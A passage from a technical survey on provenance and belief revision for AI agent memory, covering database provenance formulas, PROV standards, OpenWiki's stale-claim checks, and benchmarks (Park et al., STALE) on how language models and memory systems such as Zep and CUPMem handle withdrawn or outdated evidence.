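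Dates have this problem. The only possible subtraction keeps the first date if it is later than the second, and otherwise gives "never". Suppose a row is dated Tuesday in table A and Monday in table B. A query that takes the rows in A but not in B and joins them with B should return nothing. But A − B gives Tuesday, and joining that with B gives Monday. The equivalent query, (A joined with B) minus (B joined with B), gives Monday minus Monday, which is "never". So the date of a conclusion that depends on something being absent could change with the wording of the query.

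An agent can avoid subtraction by storing the absence as a premise: "On Sunday, the holder's list did not show K2 as revoked." In the formula, k2 stands for this premise, and the agent sets k2 to 0 when it learns of the revocation. *PUG* (2018), a framework for explaining both present and missing answers, extends this idea. Its provenance graphs can encode formulas with separate labels for a fact and its negation.

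Totals need a different solution. In Amsterdamer and colleagues' work on aggregate queries, a department has three employees with salaries of 20, 10 and 15, and a query adds them to get 45. If labels apply only to whole rows of the answer, the software needs a separate row for every group of employees who might remain after a deletion. That is seven rows for three employees and more than a thousand for ten. The paper labels the values inside the total instead:

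p1⊗20 + p2⊗10 + p3⊗15

The sign ⊗ attaches a label to a value. If the third employee's record turns out to be wrong, setting p3 to 0 leaves a total of 30. An agent that stores "the project has cost 45" without the separate amounts cannot make this correction.

### A common vocabulary for records

These formulas describe work inside a database. An agent also runs tools, calls models and receives instructions from people, often through several systems that need a common format for their records. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides one. Its three core classes are:

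- *entity*: a thing, such as a file, a record or the output of a tool
- *activity*: something that happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities, such as a scan
- *agent*: in the words of Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, "something that bears responsibility" for an activity or an entity's existence.

The third class includes people, organisations and ordinary programs as well as the AI agents discussed so far. The holder of K1 and K2 would be an agent in this sense.

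| Relation in PROV | Example |
|---|---|
| used | Sunday's check used the holder's key list |
| wasGeneratedBy | The record "K2 is valid" wasGeneratedBy Sunday's check |
| wasAssociatedWith | Sunday's check wasAssociatedWith the AI agent |
| wasDerivedFrom | "L passes" wasDerivedFrom "K2 is valid" |
| wasInvalidatedBy | A temporary scan file wasInvalidatedBy the clean-up that deleted it |

PROV is a format for recording history, and it lacks two things that a cascade needs. First, it doesn't distinguish alternatives from joint requirements. Each derivation links one entity to one other, so the links from "L passes" to its two alternative keys look the same as the links from S to L and C, both of which S requires. A developer has to mark the difference separately. Second, it has no mark for an entity that still exists but should no longer be relied on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point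 out in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance for language-model agents, that invalidation in PROV ends an entity's existence. On Thursday, the note "the agent may publish S" still exists, but the agent should no longer rely on it.

PROV also has no classes for prompts or model calls. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, add them:

- AIAgent is a kind of PROV agent.
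- AgentTool is one run of a tool by the AI agent.
- AIModelInvocation is one call to a model. It uses a Prompt and an AIModel, a record of the model's name, provider and settings, and it generates a ResponseData entity.

If a tool relies on a model's answer, a wasInformedBy link connects the tool run to the model call. Once developers add a one-line marker to each tool's code and a small wrapper around the model, the software automatically records inputs, outputs, prompts and responses.

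The researchers demonstrated the design on a workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, sensors collect data, a physics model predicts the results of several control settings, and another program scores them. An AI agent then sends the scores to GPT-4o, which chooses a setting. Each choice feeds into the next. If a choice looks wrong, an engineer can trace it back to the prompt, the scores and the original sensor data, or forward to everything that came after it.

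Souza and colleagues present five such queries but don't measure how often the records lead to the real cause of an error. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. Tracing backwards from an error is probably more useful than tracing forwards from a faulty choice. Each decision is an input to the next, so tracing forwards from a faulty choice at layer 2 reaches every later decision in a print that may have thousands of layers, including decisions the fault didn't affect.

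### Checking a claim again when its source changes

LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, uses a simpler form of provenance to keep a memory current. In its OpenWiki software, an agent writes and maintains a wiki about a codebase. The agent must list the factual claims on each page with the code that supports them (Francis, 2026, *Building Self-Correcting Memory in OpenWiki*). For example, it might store "Failed tasks are retried three times by default" with a reference to lines 393–404 of a file. The software also records the version of that code.

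At the start of every update, an ordinary program compares the recorded version of the evidence with the current one and marks the claim as stale if they differ. A stale claim needs another look but may still be true, because many changes to code don't affect the claims about it. The claim stays marked until the agent next reads the page, checks the code, and either refreshes the recorded version or corrects the claim and the page together. The comparison requires no model calls, so the amount of computation in an update depends mainly on how much code has changed.

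LangChain tested this by replaying a code repository's history and classifying 2,000 claims from wikis written with the feature and 2,000 from wikis written without it.

| Claims | Without stored evidence | With stored evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the current code | 92.9% | 97.8% |
| True earlier but no longer | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Never true | 0.7% | 0% |
| Impossible to confirm or refute | 2.9% | 1.7% |

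In one run, a code change made 17% of the claims outdated at one checkpoint, and the agent had corrected all of them by the next. The company was testing its own product on one repository, and Francis doesn't explain who or what classified the claims. The size of the drop is still encouraging, and the method uses few resources.

OpenWiki stores evidence as a plain list, like lineage, so it doesn't record whether two sources are alternatives or both necessary. This does little harm, because a change to a source prompts a recheck rather than a retraction. At worst, the agent rereads some code unnecessarily. A missing source is more serious. If a setting in another file overrides the number of retries and the agent didn't cite that file, the claim will still look current after someone changes the setting.

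For the keys, OpenWiki has the same limit as Copilot's citations, because the evidence lies outside the repository. The software would have to fetch the holder's list at every update, and even then it would detect only changes to sources that a claim cites directly. So the claim "The agent may publish S" would also have to cite the list, or include a link to "L passes" that the software could follow.

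### The inputs behind a sentence

In a database, the query determines which rows a result depends on. There is no comparable formula for what a sentence written by a language model depends on. The model processes everything in its context together, and neither its answer nor a log of the call shows which parts of the context affected the answer.

Suppose that on Tuesday a model writes "S is ready to go out" after reading the check of K1, the check of K2, the scan of C, and a colleague's message m asking for the release. A developer could try to recover the model's reasons in three ways, but none of them is reliable.

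| Source of the links | Recorded formula | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | (k1 + k2)·c | Keep S | Drop S |
| Log of everything in the context | k1·k2·c·m | Drop S (wrong) | Drop S |
| Model's own citation, if it names only the scan | c | Keep S | Keep S (wrong) |
| Removing one item at a time and asking again | c | Keep S | Keep S (wrong) |

The log records what the model received, but not what it relied on. The survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore separates use, which software can record, from dependence, which someone has to infer. It treats links that the model itself reports as the weakest kind, since the model may name sources that played no part in its answer and leave out a stored record that did.

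Removing an item and running the model again is a more direct test, but it fails when a conclusion has backup evidence. If either K1 or K2 is removed, the model still approves the release because of the other, so neither key appears to matter. To find the correct formula, the developer would have to test combinations of items. There are 16 for four items and more than a million for twenty, and the model's answers may vary between runs. The tests would also show only what influenced the model, which may not be evidence for its conclusion. The colleague's message might have made the model more willing to approve the release, but it is no evidence that S is safe.

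The developer can reduce the problem by leaving fewer steps to free text. A model can read the holder's notice and record that K2 is revoked, while a fixed query decides whether S may go out. The query's provenance is then exact, and mistakes can enter only when the model reads the notice. This works for release rules, but not for a judgment such as "this library is the best choice for the project", which may depend on a dozen documents and has no agreed rule. For such judgments, an agent still has to rely on links that a model inferred.

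## An experiment on withdrawn evidence: do language models keep what is still justified?

An agent would need no stored links between facts if its model could work out the effects of a change. Suppose that on Wednesday the context contains both key checks, the scan of C, the release rule, the conclusion that S may go out, and the notice that the holder has revoked K1. The model has everything it needs to infer that K2 still supports the release. Park and colleagues tested this ability in ten open-weight models in November 2026 and found that the models often dropped a conclusion that the remaining evidence still justified.

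### Adding a reason or taking one away

An earlier test, Belief-R, involves adding evidence, not withdrawing it. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, adapted it from a psychology experiment. A model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late. The researchers then add one of two sentences:

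- She will study late if the library stays open. Most people now answer that she may or may not study late, because they take an open library to be a further requirement.
- She will study late if she has textbooks to read. Most people keep the conclusion, because they take the textbooks to be another possible reason.

The model therefore has to distinguish "and" from "or", which is also the difference between the scan and the two keys in the release rule.

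Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and two Claude 3 models. Most of the smaller models almost never changed their answer. The larger ones changed it more often, but those that did well when the conclusion should change tended to do badly when it should stay. No model averaged more than about 50% over the two kinds of question, which is what a program that always kept its first answer would have scored. Asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly helped.

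The scoring is debatable, though. The researchers asked what "necessarily" followed, and in strict logic the sentence about opening hours doesn't weaken the rule about essays. A model that kept its conclusion was logically right but was marked wrong, because the answer key follows the majority view of human annotators.

Two later benchmarks do withdraw premises. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, 2025) adds and removes facts and rules over several turns of a conversation, and *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) makes one small edit to the premises of a logic puzzle. But Park and colleagues point out that both benchmarks remove supporting premises only where the model should drop its conclusion. A model that drops its conclusion after every withdrawal would get all of those questions right. The smallest model in Dhanda's test answered "Uncertain" to every question after an edit, so it passed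 every case in which a supporting premise had been removed.

### One question, asked twice

Park and colleagues give a model a set of evidence E₀ and a question. After it answers, they withdraw some items, R, and ask the same question again. The evidence still in force is

E₁ = E₀ \ R,

that is, E₀ without R. The original evidence and the model's own first answer stay in the conversation, as they would in an agent's context. The second answer is correct if it follows from E₁. In *answer-preserving* cases, E₁ leads to the same answer as E₀. In *answer-changing* cases, it leads to a different one.

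In SimplePriority, the simplest of the four datasets, the task is to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The answer is B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority. B is still the right choice, because it has the highest score. In the answer-changing version, A scores 9 and B scores 7, so withdrawing the statement changes the answer from B to A.

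The researchers adapted the other three datasets from existing benchmarks. The table gives their illustrative examples.

| Dataset | Evidence and first answer | Withdrawal that leaves the answer | Withdrawal that changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | Mary moved to the kitchen, then to the garden. She is in the garden. | The move to the kitchen | The move to the garden: she is in the kitchen |
| FOLIO | Every cat is an animal, Milo is a cat, Anna is a teacher. "Milo is an animal" is true. | Anna is a teacher | Milo is a cat: unknown |
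| ProofWriter | Anne is blue and kind. Blue people are quiet, and so are kind people. "Anne is quiet" is true. | Anne is blue | Anne is blue, Anne is kind: unknown |

The ProofWriter example has the same structure as the two keys, since either fact about Anne is enough. In the FOLIO example, by contrast, the premise about Anna never supported the conclusion, so a model that changes its answer there has dropped a belief that lost nothing. (The real ProofWriter questions also withdraw some unrelated facts or rules, so that both versions lose three items.)

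The ten models have between 4 and 32 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. After the withdrawal, each model was tested both answering directly and answering after a short written explanation, which the researchers call short chain-of-thought.

### What the models kept

| Dataset | First answer correct | Should stay, direct | Should stay, with explanation | Should change, direct | Should change, with explanation |
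|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

Every model could do the selection task before the evidence was withdrawn. Afterwards, when answering directly, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change but only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same. Writing an explanation raised accuracy to 74.5% in the cases where the answer should stay the same. Across the four datasets, accuracy in these cases was lower than for the models' first answers, by 30.3 percentage points when they answered directly and 10.7 points when they explained themselves.

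The models behind these averages performed very differently. On SimplePriority, Qwen3-32B kept the right answer in 97.8% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 91.1% and Gemma-3-27B in 89.3%. The two OLMo models kept it in less than 1%, and Mistral-7B in 5.4%. Size only roughly predicted performance, as Qwen3-14B (17.1%) did worse than Qwen3-4B (29.2%). An explanation raised Qwen3-14B to 97.5% but Mistral-7B only to 9.0%.

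The logic datasets were hard even for the largest model. Qwen3-32B first answered 82.2% of the FOLIO questions correctly, but after an answer-preserving withdrawal it got only 40.8% right when answering directly and 62.6% with an explanation. FOLIO's high score on answer-changing cases is less impressive than it looks because the right answer there is always "Unknown", so a model that couldn't solve the original puzzle can still score by answering "Unknown" whenever something disappears. This would explain why the models did better after these withdrawals (81.3%) than before them (63.1%). The FOLIO figures also rest on only 24 original problems, which the researchers turned into 500 test cases by renaming things, reordering premises and negating conclusions.

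### Dropping the conclusion with one of its reasons

In Doyle's notation, the selection task offers two justifications for choosing B:

- ⟨B has priority | – → choose B⟩
- ⟨B has the highest score | someone has priority → choose B⟩

When B loses its priority, the justification based on priority becomes invalid and the one based on the score becomes valid. Doyle's system would search for the second justification and keep "choose B". Many of the models answered as if they had skipped that search.

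The written explanations show how this happens in particular cases. In one, the scores are U 701, X 774 and S 837, and S loses its priority. Two Gemma models stated the fallback rule correctly but then wrote that X had the highest score, at 774. They had dropped S as a candidate when it had lost only its priority. When the researchers swapped the scores of S and X, the same mistake produced the right answer, because X then had the highest score. High accuracy on cases where the withdrawal changes the answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has compared all the candidates that remain eligible.

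In one ProofWriter case, a conclusion is both stored as a fact and derivable by a rule. The evidence includes "the bald eagle is blue", "the bald eagle is big" and "if the bald eagle is big then it is blue". After the researchers withdrew the first statement, the other two still implied it. All five models whose explanations the researchers examined missed this and answered "Unknown" or "False". Gemma-3-27B, for example, wrote that no remaining rule could show that the eagle was blue. Qwen3-32B answered correctly when it replied directly but incorrectly when it explained itself.

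When the researchers withdrew the rule as well, the right answer became "Unknown", but both Qwen models wrote that nothing supported the statement and then concluded that it was false. Doyle's labels are meant to prevent this confusion between OUT and false. The researchers picked these cases partly because many models failed them, so they illustrate the mistakes but don't show how common each one is.

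Dropping a justified conclusion may only delay a release, but it does more harm in a memory where conclusions depend on other conclusions and a model decides at each step what to remove. Suppose a fact loses one of its reasons at each of three steps but remains justified throughout. If the model keeps a justified conclusion 74.5% of the time, and its errors are independent, the fact survives all three steps only about 41% of the time.

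### Instructions, training and attention

Adding an instruction to the prompt helped only slightly. Park and colleagues tried thirteen instructions on five of the models, placing each one between the withdrawal and the repeated question. One included the sentence "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported." The instructions to review the remaining evidence worked best, but they raised direct accuracy on answer-preserving cases by only 3.2 points on average. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on SimplePriority and fell by 0.8 on FOLIO. General advice to be careful and accurate added 1.4 points. Even these small differences are uncertain, because the models generated their first answers separately for the runs without an instruction.

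Training had a much larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned the same five models with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They trained a separate set of weights for each dataset, then tested the SimplePriority weights on the other three datasets without further training. The table shows the average change in direct accuracy, in percentage points.

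| Tested on | Should stay, trained on the same dataset | Should stay, trained on SimplePriority | Should change, trained on the same dataset | Should change, trained on SimplePriority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | +44.5 | – | +9.2 | – |
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +6.0 | +2.3 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +2.0 | +33.7 | +2.6 |
| bAbI | +31.5 | +5.8 | +44.7 | +5.1 |

After training, all five models kept the right answer on SimplePriority in at least 98.8% of cases, but little of this carried over. The effect on FOLIO ranged from a gain of 23.4 points for Gemma-3-4B to a loss of 10.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The models may have learned the patterns of one dataset rather than a general habit of checking what evidence remains.

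Training carried over better to a new task in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The models in this experiment keep a list of hypotheses that fit the evidence, such as possible rules behind number triples or possible faults in a circuit. When the researchers correct an earlier piece of evidence, a hypothesis that it had excluded may have to return to the list. Qwen3.5-9B failed on 62.7% of the circuit corrections, counting a correction as failed if any of three attempts was wrong. Reinforcement learning on the number rules alone, with a reward for lists close to the correct one, cut the circuit failure rate to 21.4%. The transfer may have been easier because both tasks require a list of surviving hypotheses.

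Park and colleagues also looked for signs of what a model relies on when it answers again. At each position in a text, a language model uses *attention* to draw on earlier positions. They blocked attention from the last position of the input to the original evidence, to the model's first answer, or to both. On answer-preserving SimplePriority cases, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, while blocking the first answer raised it by 0.9. On FOLIO, neither block made much difference. On bAbI, blocking both lowered accuracy by 39.3 points.

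The researchers conclude that the results don't establish whether a model reassesses the evidence at all, and warn against inferring that models reread it in some tasks and not in others. They blocked only one position, and the words that the model generated afterwards could still draw on everything. Other positions may also have absorbed information from the evidence before the blocked one would have used it. The comparison run had separately generated first answers and used different software.

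### Models that withdraw too little

Other tests have found the opposite error. Dhanda reports that Qwen3-4B kept its old answer after an edit that should have changed it in 60% of the cases it had first answered correctly, although that test had only 20 puzzles for this model.

In *NAQD Env*, Abouzahra (2026) gave three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters a list of planned actions, the premises each depended on, and a series of events such as revoked permissions. The models had to choose one of eight responses for each action, and they withdrew at most 6% of the actions that had just lost their support. Llama-3.1-8B withdrew none of 754, yet on SimplePriority it changed its answer correctly in 96.8% of cases. The longer instructions, the number of options or a limit on answer length may explain some of the difference. A model's success with one form of withdrawal doesn't guarantee success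 with another.

The benchmark includes 34 actions with two alternative sources of support, one of which fails. All three models correctly left all 34 in place, but only because they left nearly everything in place. Abouzahra then fine-tuned the smallest model twice. The version trained without examples of surviving alternatives wrongly withdrew 26 of the 34 actions. The version trained with them withdrew none, and it also caught 86% of the necessary withdrawals in the same group of tests. Only one model of each kind was trained, so this is suggestive at most, but it fits the pattern in the other experiments. A model that learns only from cases where the conclusion should fall may learn to drop every conclusion that loses a reason.

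### What nobody has tested on larger models

The evidence on leading models comes from tests of other abilities. *AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 2,400 artificial scenarios based on the AGM postulates. All seven usually accepted new information and stayed consistent. But over several successive revisions, they held on to retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new information did not affect. The two models trained for step-by-step reasoning were better at a single revision but got worse faster over several.

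In a pilot study on 135 number-rule problems with irrelevant remarks mixed in, Xu and colleagues measured error rates of 20.0% for GPT-5.2, 31.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 46.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus. They report results on corrected evidence for only two models, which have 7 and 9 billion parameters.

None of these studies tested whether a leading commercial model keeps a conclusion after one of several reasons for it is withdrawn. Park and colleagues tested models only up to 32 billion parameters and allowed only brief explanations. Qwen3-32B's results on SimplePriority suggest that a stronger model would find the selection task easy, and one that can reason at length would probably also do much better on the logic puzzles. It is unknown how such a model would perform with hundreds of facts or after a long series of withdrawals. The experiments are also easier than an agent's usual work because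 a message states exactly which evidence no longer counts. An agent often has to work that out from a new fact that doesn't mention the old one.

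## Zep and the STALE benchmark: noticing that a new fact ends an old one

Zep, a company that sells a memory service for AI agents, uses a language model to compare each new fact with related old ones and detect when an old one is no longer true. Its software also stores the dates when each fact started and stopped being true. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes Graphiti, the open-source program behind the service.

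### Episodes, entities and facts

When a chat message, a document or a piece of structured data arrives, Graphiti saves it unchanged as an *episode*. A model reads the episode and the four messages before it, and lists the *entities* the episode mentions, such as people, places and products. Graphiti searches the store for entities with similar names or descriptions, and the model decides whether each listed entity is already stored under another name. This step could merge "K2" and "the backup key", which a Doyle-style system would keep as unrelated nodes.

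The model then extracts *facts*, each linking two entities. "The holder lists K1 as valid" and "the holder has revoked K1" both link the holder to K1. Graphiti links each fact and its episode in both directions, so a developer can go from a fact to the original message, or from a message to everything the model extracted from it. According to Zep's *Context Graph overview*, this provenance identifies a source but doesn't guarantee that the source or the fact is correct.

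### Two timelines

Graphiti attaches four dates to each fact, two about the world and two about the store. Suppose the agent checks K1 on Monday and the holder revokes it on Wednesday, but the agent doesn't read the notice until Friday.

| Date | Timeline | Meaning | "The holder lists K1 as valid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid from | World | When the fact became true | Monday |
| Invalid from | World | When it stopped being true | Wednesday |
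| Created | Store | When Graphiti recorded the fact | Monday |
| Expired | Store | When Graphiti marked it as ended | Friday |

On Friday evening, the agent can answer three different questions from these dates.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is K1 valid now? | No | The fact ended on Wednesday |
| Was K1 valid on Thursday? | No | The fact ended on Wednesday |
| What did the store show on Thursday? | K1 valid | The record did not expire until Friday |

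The difference between the last two answers matters if the agent published another package on Thursday, signed only with K1. Someone has to withdraw that package because it should not have gone out. But the agent acted correctly on what its memory contained, and the remedy is to read revocation notices sooner. An auditor who knew only when K1 was revoked might conclude that the agent had ignored the revocation, while one who knew only when the store recorded it might conclude that K1 became invalid on Friday and that Thursday's release was sound.

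A model works out the world dates from the text, using the time of the message to turn phrases like "two weeks ago" into dates. If a fact is in the present tense, the model's instructions are to use the date of the message as the start, and not to infer dates from related events. "Valid from Monday" therefore often means only that somebody mentioned the fact on Monday. None of the four dates records when anyone last checked the fact.

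The present-tense rule can also make Graphiti record the correction of a mistake as a change in the world. Suppose the agent misreads Tuesday's report and stores "the scan found C clean", and a colleague writes on Wednesday, "C is infected." Graphiti would date the infection from Wednesday, so the store would show file C as clean on Tuesday, although it had been infected all along.

### How a fact ends

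When a new fact arrives, Graphiti searches for existing facts with a related meaning, and a model judges whether the new one contradicts any of them. If two contradictory facts overlap in time, Graphiti marks the old one as ending when the new one starts. It keeps the old fact, so the store can still answer questions about the past.

Rasmussen and colleagues write that Graphiti consistently gives priority to new information. So if the model judged that Friday's chat remark that K2 is fine contradicted the recorded revocation, Graphiti would end the revocation, no matter who made the remark.

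The search for contradictions would probably also miss Thursday's problem, because the notice about K2 doesn't contradict the permission to publish S. Graphiti links a fact to the episode it came from, so the permission is linked to the message in which the agent announced it, but not to "L passes" or K2. When Graphiti marks a fact as ended, it doesn't review the conclusions that relied on it.

Old conclusions can also survive in Graphiti's summaries. Graphiti writes a short description of each entity and revises it when the entity comes up again. An agent receives these descriptions along with the most relevant facts, but only the facts have date ranges. If the description of L reads "passes verification", a notice that mentions only K2 won't prompt Graphiti to revise it.

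At question time, the software finds facts by shared words, similar meaning and closeness in the graph, and passes the top results to the answering model. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026), which proposes a rival memory design, criticises Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves facts. An ended fact can rank above its replacement, but its date range appears beside it, which shows that it has ended. The model may not use those dates, though. Poikarayil and colleagues found that models gave outdated answers even though the prompt stated which record was newer. They recommend that memory systems withdraw replaced facts, rank them lower or explicitly mark them as inactive.

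Rasmussen and colleagues tested Zep on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. With the full history of about 115,000 tokens, GPT-4o answered 60.2% of the questions correctly and took 29 seconds on average. With about 1,600 tokens selected by Zep, it answered 71.2% correctly in under three seconds. On questions about facts that a user later changed, Zep raised GPT-4o's score from 78.2% to 83.3% but lowered the smaller GPT-4o-mini's from 76.9% to 74.4%. The researchers suggest that weaker models may need help understanding the dates. The company that makes Zep ran this test, and the users in the chats state their changes openly.

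### Changes that nobody announces

People often don't say that something has changed. A user who cycles to work says one day, "I broke my leg while playing basketball yesterday", and doesn't mention the bike. The benchmark *STALE*, published in May 2026, consists of 400 scenarios like this. In each, a later statement implies, given ordinary knowledge of the world, that an earlier belief no longer holds, but nobody in the conversation denies, corrects or withdraws that belief.

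The scenarios contain two types of conflict:

- In a *same-attribute* conflict, both statements concern the same aspect of the user's life. A user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.
- In a *propagated* conflict, a change in one aspect undermines a belief about another. The broken leg changes the user's health, which rules out the cycling commute for now.

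Thursday's revocation of K2 resembles a propagated conflict, because it undermines the permission to publish S without mentioning that permission. But the release rule states the connection between K2 and S, whereas nobody writes down that commuting by bike requires two working legs. To represent the habit in Doyle's notation, a programmer would need an out-list with an entry for every event that could interrupt it, including a broken leg, a stolen bike and a new job in another city. A language model can use its general knowledge to recognise such connections without a list.

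Models wrote most of the material, starting from a list of 104 attributes such as bedtime, pets and debts. One model wrote the old statement, another wrote a new statement that undermines it, and an automatic check rejected pairs in which the change was too obvious. At least one researcher then reviewed each scenario. The researchers placed the two statements in separate conversations and added unrelated conversations to make a history of 50 conversations and about 150,000 tokens.

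Each scenario has three questions, for a total of 1,200. The first column uses simpler names than the researchers' own, which are state resolution, premise resistance and implicit policy adaptation.

| Kind of question | Example for the broken leg | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still cycle to the office? | Recognises that this has probably changed |
| Loaded | Since the user enjoys cycling to work, what new route would you suggest? | Rejects the assumption |
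| Practical | I have a meeting at the office tomorrow. How should I get there? | Suggests something other than cycling |

The practical request is closest to normal use. It mentions neither the bike nor the leg, so the model has to apply the new fact without being reminded of it.

Some of the conflicts depend on debatable inferences. In one, a user accustomed to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The model should infer that the user has moved, but the user could be on holiday. The scoring allows for this in the direct questions, where the model only has to recognise that the old belief may no longer hold.

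### Recognising a change without acting on it

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the models that read the whole history, with 55.2% of its answers correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for selected systems. The column for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the project's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*. The memory systems LightMem and Zep both ran with GPT-4o-mini.

| Conflict and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | LightMem | Zep |
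|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute, direct | 92.0 | 76.0 | 50.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 10.0 |
| Same attribute, loaded | 30.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Same attribute, practical | 71.0 | 39.0 | 42.5 | 29.0 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
| Propagated, direct | 69.0 | 42.0 | 21.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 3.0 |
| Propagated, loaded | 14.0 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Propagated, practical | 55.0 | 23.0 | 36.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
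| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 6.0 |

On same-attribute conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the outdated belief in 92% of cases when asked directly, but rejected it in only 30% when the question presupposed it. The other models accepted the false assumption almost every time. This is worrying for agents because people's requests often contain assumptions, as in "S passed on Tuesday, so please publish it".

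Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers. The researchers compared its grades with their own on 240 answers, and the grades agreed on 95.8% of them. In most of the other cases, the model rejected a good answer. On practical requests it rejected about one in six answers that a person had accepted, so the true scores there are probably a little higher.

Zep scored 6.0%, below GPT-4o-mini without a memory system. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Zep, which had to find the two conversations that mattered. The history was too long for GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers cut unrelated conversations and always kept those two. Zep's own test is a more useful comparison. In it, Zep with GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 74.4% of LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, where the user announces the change. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but a gap this large suggests that Graphiti's comparison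 step catches explicit contradictions much better than implied ones.

A memory system that scores low on STALE can still do well on other tests. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) compared several of these systems on a different test, with Gemini 3 Flash as the answering model. A-MEM, which got 5.1% on STALE, scored 88.4% on this test, almost the same as a model given the full context. Graphiti ranked in the middle.

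### Old and new records side by side

LightMem did better than the other existing memory systems, so the researchers examined where it failed. When LightMem stores a new record, it retrieves the three most related old ones, and a model judges whether any of them needs an update. In 60.5% of cases the outdated record was among the three, but the model marked only 3.3% of those records for updating. The rest stayed in the store unchanged, alongside the newer facts that had made them outdated.

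Finding the new evidence at question time didn't solve the problem. The 20 records LightMem retrieved included the new evidence for 77.5% of direct and loaded questions. When they did, LightMem still failed 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of the loaded ones. The outdated record ranked first in more than 80% of cases for both kinds, because a question about the old belief resembles the record of it. The outdated record ranked first for only 25.5% of practical requests, but LightMem still failed 78.6% of those for which it had retrieved the new evidence.

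In one example of this pattern, a user based in Seattle later mentions settling into a new place in Austin. When asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, LightMem correctly answered that they had moved. But when asked for Seattle neighbourhood resources, as if the user still lived there, it retrieved the Seattle record first and the highest-ranked Austin record tenth, and began its answer with advice about Seattle.

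Models that read the whole history may have a similar gap. The researchers measured attention in two Qwen3.5 models. The question attended clearly to both the old and the new conversation, but the new conversation attended to the old one barely more than to an unrelated neighbour. This suggests that the models don't reconcile the two statements while reading and have to choose between them when a question arrives. The analysis used at most 20 examples per group, and attention patterns don't establish what caused an answer.

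### CUPMem: deciding when the news arrives

The researchers built a prototype, CUPMem, that settles the conflict when it stores new information instead of waiting for a question. Its store covers ten areas of a person's life, such as health and mobility, or routine and transport. Each area contains slots like "current commute mode". Some slots hold only one current value, and others hold several. Every entry has a date, supporting evidence and a status of active or stale.

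For the user with the broken leg, CUPMem would work as follows:

1. A model reads the new conversation and picks out the passages that affect the user's present circumstances. It skips passing requests and remarks about the distant past.
2. It turns each passage into a proposed entry, such as "the user has a broken leg" under health and mobility, with the quoted evidence and a confidence score.
3. It compares the proposal with existing entries in the same slot, and then adds it, refines or replaces an old entry, or changes nothing.
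4. The software gathers older entries that the news might affect. It takes them from the area that has changed, from areas that a model expects to be affected, here routine and transport, and, in limited number, from the rest of the store.
5. A model decides the fate of each of these entries. It can keep the entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the slot as unknown. "Commutes by bike" becomes stale, and the commute slot becomes unknown because the user hasn't mentioned another way to get to work.
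6. When a question arrives, a model lists what it presupposes and checks whether the store supports this. The answering model may use active entries as the present state and stale ones only as history.

The "unknown" mark does the same job as Doyle's OUT label. The search in step 4 resembles a cascade, but it uses no dependency edges. Instead, a model predicts for each new conversation which old beliefs the news might undermine. CUPMem can therefore handle connections that nobody recorded, but it can also miss them. It also can't restore a belief as Doyle's system does, because none of the four decisions in step 5 reactivates a stale entry. When the leg heals, CUPMem can record that the user is cycling again only from a new conversation.

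With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for the same model without it.

| Kind of question | GPT-4o-mini, same attribute | CUPMem, same attribute | GPT-4o-mini, propagated | CUPMem, propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 30.0% | 91.0% | 9.5% | 89.0% |
| Loaded | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Practical | 11.0% | 32.0% | 1.5% | 43.0% |

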